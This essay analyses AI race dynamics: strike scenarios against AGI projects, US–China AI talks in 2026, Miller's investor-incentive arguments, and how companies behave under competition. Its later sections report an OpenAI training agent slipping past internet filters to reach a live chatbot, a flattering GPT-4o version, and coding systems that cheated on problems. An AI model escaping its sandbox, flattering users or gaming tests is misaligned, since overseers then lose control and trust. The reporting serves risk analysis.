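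Nor would bombing necessarily stop a programme for good. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models strikes as a delay, and varies how much of a country's computing power they destroy, whether they also hit the supply chain, and whether they continue. It also considers whether the country that was hit moves its remaining chips to its leading project, which could undo part of the damage. A short delay might be enough for the president in Scenario 4, who is only a few months behind, but a president who wanted a decade's delay would probably have to keep bombing.

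One commenter under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong discussion of the theory, complained that the theory presents what its proponents want as bound to happen. The complaint seems fair, because governments could sabotage a frightening project, but they could also negotiate, copy it or fail to notice it.

The CNAS report shows that this kind of planning has moved into ordinary policy work. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that infiltration and cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Conventional bombs could also destroy data centres, so his analysis does not require the thousand hydrogen bombs of Scenario 5.

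According to the French account *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, and he doesn't call for an attack. He recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, preparations to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI, and diplomatic channels with China about AI. He also rejects the premise that makes Miller's president desperate, arguing that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail.

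China's likely reaction is another difficulty. Miller's president hopes to prevent retaliation by promising good treatment, but a country that controlled everything could break that promise without being punished. 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news report, says that Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, responded to the Stokes report by warning that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but a nuclear power seems more likely to make a threat like his than to stay silent, which is what Scenario 4 requires of China. American data centres are also easy to find and can't be hidden at sea as submarine-based missiles can.

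Nuclear weapons might in principle restrain even a country that had AGI. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, points out that an arsenal able to survive a first strike deters enemies with overwhelming conventional superiority, and that discussions of AGI generally leave this out. Miller considered it in Scenario 5, where the president knows that China can retaliate but attacks anyway, believing that a superintelligence will repair the damage. Deterrence is weaker against a leader who thinks almost any catastrophe can be reversed.

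### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A three-day summit in Washington followed in September. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two sides agreed on a way to communicate about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthroughs.

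The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. If the term now covers all AI, the forum's name is less significant than it sounds.

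Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said both were strongly interested in superintelligence, though he didn't define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

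The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The pledge might prevent a war that starts with a machine's mistake, but it would do nothing about Miller's scenarios, in which a human makes every decision.

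Public statements from the September summit were vague about the danger. The new channel is for discussing the risks and benefits of AI. A paper published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more directly that no country can manage the most serious risks alone, and that the two governments should discuss AI safety whenever they meet at a high level. Tsinghua is a prominent university, but the paper is not an official position.

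None of the measures reported so far limits how fast either country may develop AI or lets one inspect the other's data centres. In RAND's model of the race, incentives favour speed until countries design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. The incident channel could help build that understanding, but only if each side believes what the other tells it. Miller's president and premier could already talk to each other, but a warning would have been more convincing with evidence that Chinese engineers could test themselves, such as a description of a dangerous failure and the steps to reproduce it.

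## Why firms and investors would fund dangerous AI

Governments might race because they fear each other. Miller thought companies would take similar risks for money, and that investors might even prefer the more dangerous projects. Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, his 2012 chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, describes a firm whose attempt to build an AGI can end in three ways:

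- **Unsuccessful:** the firm fails to build an AGI and its investors lose money.
- **Riches:** the AGI does very profitable work, such as writing software or caring for old people, and money still has value.
- **Foom:** an intelligence explosion destroys the value of money.

A Foom could make money worthless without being a disaster. Money could lose its value because everyone is dead, but also because nothing is scarce any more or because new rulers ignore old property rights. In each case, investors would have gained nothing by buying shares beforehand.

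### Betting on the worlds where money survives

In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Miller compared buying such shares to a bet about an asteroid. If a huge asteroid might hit the Earth and kill everyone, he argued, you should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if you lose, nobody will be left to collect.

An investor choosing between the firm's shares and a government bond can reason in the same way. The shares do better if the outcome is Riches, and the bond does better if the firm is Unsuccessful. After a Foom, both are worthless. So the investor can ignore Fooms and look only at the firm's chances in the worlds where money survives:

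chance that matters to the investor = Riches ÷ (Riches + Unsuccessful)

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of returning 50 times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. If all its failures are harmless, a dollar invested is worth 50 cents on average, and a bond that repays the dollar is better. Now suppose that in every 100 attempts, 90 of the 99 failures are Fooms. Money still has value in only ten cases, and the firm succeeds in one of them, so the dollar is worth $5 on average across those ten. The investment is worth more even though the firm is no more likely to succeed, because most of its failures now end the world, and a bond would then be worthless too.

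Miller's own example is more extreme. He compares a plan with no danger of a Foom to a "shotgun" plan, in which the firm writes thousands of self-improving programs and hopes that one of them makes money:

| Plan | Riches | Unsuccessful | Foom | Chance of Riches if money survives | Value of $1 if Riches pays $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, harmless failures | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% | $0.50 |
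| Illustration, mostly Fooms | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | $5 |
| Miller's safe plan | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | $25 |
| Miller's shotgun plan | 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% | $25 |

A self-interested investor should like Miller's two plans equally. Nor does that investor have a reason to care whether a Foom would bring utopia or extinction. If the lethal version were slightly cheaper to build, the firm could raise money for it more easily.

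But people can also spend their money instead of investing it. In the illustration with 90% Fooms, a dollar in the firm is worth 50 cents and a dollar in the bond is worth 10 cents, averaged over all outcomes, including the Fooms. Somebody who believed these numbers should prefer the shares to the bond, but would probably do better to spend the money now, since a dollar spent today is worth a dollar. Miller's argument explains which projects savers would choose, but a serious danger of a Foom would also discourage them from saving.

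The argument also requires investors who are too small to affect the outcome. Miller counts almost everyone as small, including a billionaire with $100 million of IBM stock. He admits that his results matter less if people care about even a slight chance of bringing about a utopia. As evidence that they mostly don't, he notes that many believers in an intelligence explosion, including himself, thought donations to the Singularity Institute would improve humanity's chances but still spent money on holidays, sweets and video games.

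### Why a firm might avoid a friendly design

Miller also argued that a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for building friendly AI in order to attract investors. Suppose a firm that builds an AGI can then choose between Riches and a Foom. If it has used the friendly framework, a Foom would be a utopia, and by then both the staff and the shareholders would prefer that to profits. But people who never bought a share would enjoy the utopia just as much, so a self-interested investor has no reason to pay for it. The firm could promise to choose Riches, but investors would not believe it.

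If a Foom would kill everyone instead, the promise is easy to believe. The firm can therefore raise money more easily by making the friendly framework hard to use, much as a general might burn a bridge to prove that the army won't retreat. But this also makes an accidental Foom more likely to be a catastrophe.

This argument is clever, but it works only if investors understand the framework well enough to fear it and a firm can decide whether an explosion happens. Miller mentions an exception in a footnote, where he says a firm might adopt the framework if it made commercial failure less likely and didn't guarantee that a Foom the firm chose would be a utopia. That exception probably matters more than the rule, because customers want an AI that does what they ask, and some of the work that makes AI safer also makes it easier to sell.

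Hanson's reply, printed with Miller's chapter, accepts the logic but questions who would own the firm. Hanson thought a private company was more likely than a publicly traded one to attempt an ambitious, risky AI project. Private firms made 54.5% of American non-residential fixed investment in 2007, and seemed 3.5 times as responsive to new opportunities as public firms. A controlling shareholder manages 83.2% of private firms. Such an owner can change what the firm does, so has a reason to think about worlds in which money is worthless. Hanson suggested that if neglect of those worlds is the problem, we might prefer private firms to do this research.

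That only partly answers the argument about small investors. An owner who fears death will be more careful than a shareholder who ignores it, but may still give little weight to eight billion other lives. Hanson also describes an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product, and this is the stronger objection. If no single firm's failure can end the world, investors have no Fooms to ignore when they estimate their returns.

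### What competition adds

So far the firm has had no rivals. To show what rivals change, Miller tells a story about people who each find a magic book for summoning a genie and must choose how powerful to make it. A genie that is too weak is useless, and one that is too strong escapes control and kills everyone. The safe limit is the same for all of them, but nobody knows what it is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit is equally likely to be low or high. A summoner working alone has to take both possibilities seriously. Now add rivals who have a 90% chance of destroying the world if the limit is low, but only a 10% chance if it is high. Our summoner's choice matters only if the rivals don't kill everyone:

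low limit, and the rivals do no harm: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

high limit, and the rivals do no harm: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The limit is high in nine out of ten cases where the choice matters, so the summoner should choose a stronger genie. The rivals reason the same way and choose stronger genies too. This makes the low-limit world even more hopeless and gives everyone a reason to raise the power again. Miller's 2023 essay presents a simpler version of this argument, in which each developer assumes that somebody else will cause any disaster that is coming.

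The effect disappears if the dangers are perfectly correlated, so that either every firm's AI gets out of control or none does. Competition can also discourage risk. Gold is worth less if many genies are making it, so there is less reason to risk death for it. Miller concluded that competition's overall effect on a commercial firm's risk-taking was ambiguous, but that it clearly encourages risk if the competitors are the American and Chinese militaries. Each would suffer greatly if only the other side had a controllable genie, so each should choose a more powerful one.

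### The mine and the monster

Muehlhauser, interviewing Miller for MIRI, raised an obvious objection. Nobody can stop an asteroid, but investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project. Miller answered with a story about a mine that probably contains a very valuable metal. Digging might also wake a monster that would destroy civilisation. (He borrowed both the metal and the monster from Tolkien.)

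The mine's promoter tells a worried investor that others will put up the money, including people who don't believe in monsters. The project can probably go ahead without any one person's contribution. If it doesn't, somebody else will work the mine eventually, because the metal's military value will lead some nation to seek it. The investor will face the monster in any case and might as well have a share of the metal. What matters to a selfish investor is therefore not how dangerous the mine is, but

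the chance of disaster if I invest − the chance of disaster if I don't

and for most investors that is close to zero.

Each investor's effect on the risk is close to zero, but it still matters. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and depends equally on a million investors, and nobody would replace an investor who pulled out. Each investor then adds one ten-millionth to the risk, which across eight billion people is 800 expected deaths. A selfish investor can ignore these deaths, which is why Miller treats a bad Foom as a kind of pollution. Unless someone else would invest in their place, a decent investor can't.

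The nation in the story makes this more plausible, because a government might dig even if every private investor refused. Investors in the commercial race can therefore use the military race as an excuse. That excuse would be much weaker if the United States and China had an agreement that each could verify, but Miller didn't expect one. In his chapter, he argued that militarily advanced countries would be wary of restricting AI research at home, and that no world body could force them to. He put his hope in charities that might make friendly AI cheaper to build.

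In 2024, in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, Miller repeated that any AI firm that slows down risks being overtaken, and this time he proposed letting the existing firms collude to slow the race. Economists normally dislike collusion because it raises prices and reduces innovation, but here less innovation is the aim. Miller conceded that the firms might become too powerful, or even take over the world. One commenter replied that every firm in the cartel would have a large incentive to cheat. An American cartel also wouldn't slow Chinese firms unless they joined it, so the two governments would probably still have to cooperate.

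Miller's 2018 Quillette article *Google's China Ambitions Threaten US National Security*, which isn't about superintelligence, describes a different way competition could bring a company under a government's influence. In its opening scenario, China threatens to have Google turn American voters against the president unless the US Navy leaves the Taiwan Strait. Google might comply because search engine research costs the same however many people use the engine. A competitor with access to Chinese users could spend more on research, and might then beat Google in the West as well. Miller considered barring search companies that operate in dictatorships from the American market or, less drastically, limiting what technology companies may censor.

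### How AI companies behave under competition

Many of today's AI companies are hurrying, but that doesn't prove that competition is the cause, since a monopolist would also want to earn money sooner.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous speed is. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues that competition already makes companies cut corners. Around 2023, they sometimes kept a finished model for many months before releasing it. By 2025, their own documents typically described outside tests lasting a few days to a few weeks.

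Brundage accepts that companies' improved testing explains some of the change. But if it explained all of the change, he argues, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and AI coding systems reportedly cheated on problems.

This is decent evidence of haste, but weaker evidence of its cause. Faults can also reach the public because nobody knows how to remove them. The companies' written policies are better evidence of the cause. Brundage says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state that they may relax their safeguards if others do. A company without rivals would have no use for such a clause. But the clause only permits a company to relax its safeguards, and it would be much better evidence if a company used it and named the competitor responsible.

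Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that quick, open development of AGI could make the world more stable, because governments are most likely to misjudge each other during a long period of uncertainty. But her argument is about war between states and doesn't address Brundage's complaint about testing. It also depends on openness, which close competitors have good reasons to avoid.

Companies sometimes use the rivalry with China as an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025, a Meta-funded group ran advertisements about the race and warned that state laws would help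 China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, using it to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data.

These companies might have opposed costly rules anyway, so their lobbying isn't evidence that fear of China made them less careful. Some may express that fear mainly as a sales technique. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI, and one official later concluded that he was pitching for funding. Transformer, whose main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks, considers the whole race overstated, partly because China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI. But exaggerating the race can still make AI less safe if it leads legislators to reject a testing law.

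OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to fit into Miller's account. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's internet filters and reached a public chatbot, though OpenAI had meant it to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and all work in which they used tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case, the argument that the system was safe, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

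OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Axios had reported that OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks in August.

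So a leading company can pause without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The September pause was short, though, and came after something had gone wrong. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI would have found the gap earlier without competition, and an unhurried company could also make a mistake like a faulty filter.

The Chinese company Moonshot took a precaution before any accident with the model concerned. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, because it didn't want a free model to extend the limits of what AI hackers can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

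| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot gave up about a sixth of its possible improvement over its previous model, and as a result fell behind a domestic competitor on this test. This is some evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will sacrifice all caution to win.

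Moonshot's motives may have been mixed. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If Moonshot was preparing for those rules, it held back partly because of the government and not only out of conscience. It also gave up fairly little. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and most customers probably care more about coding than about hacking. A precaution that made Moonshot fall behind in coding would be a much harder test of whether it can be careful and still compete.
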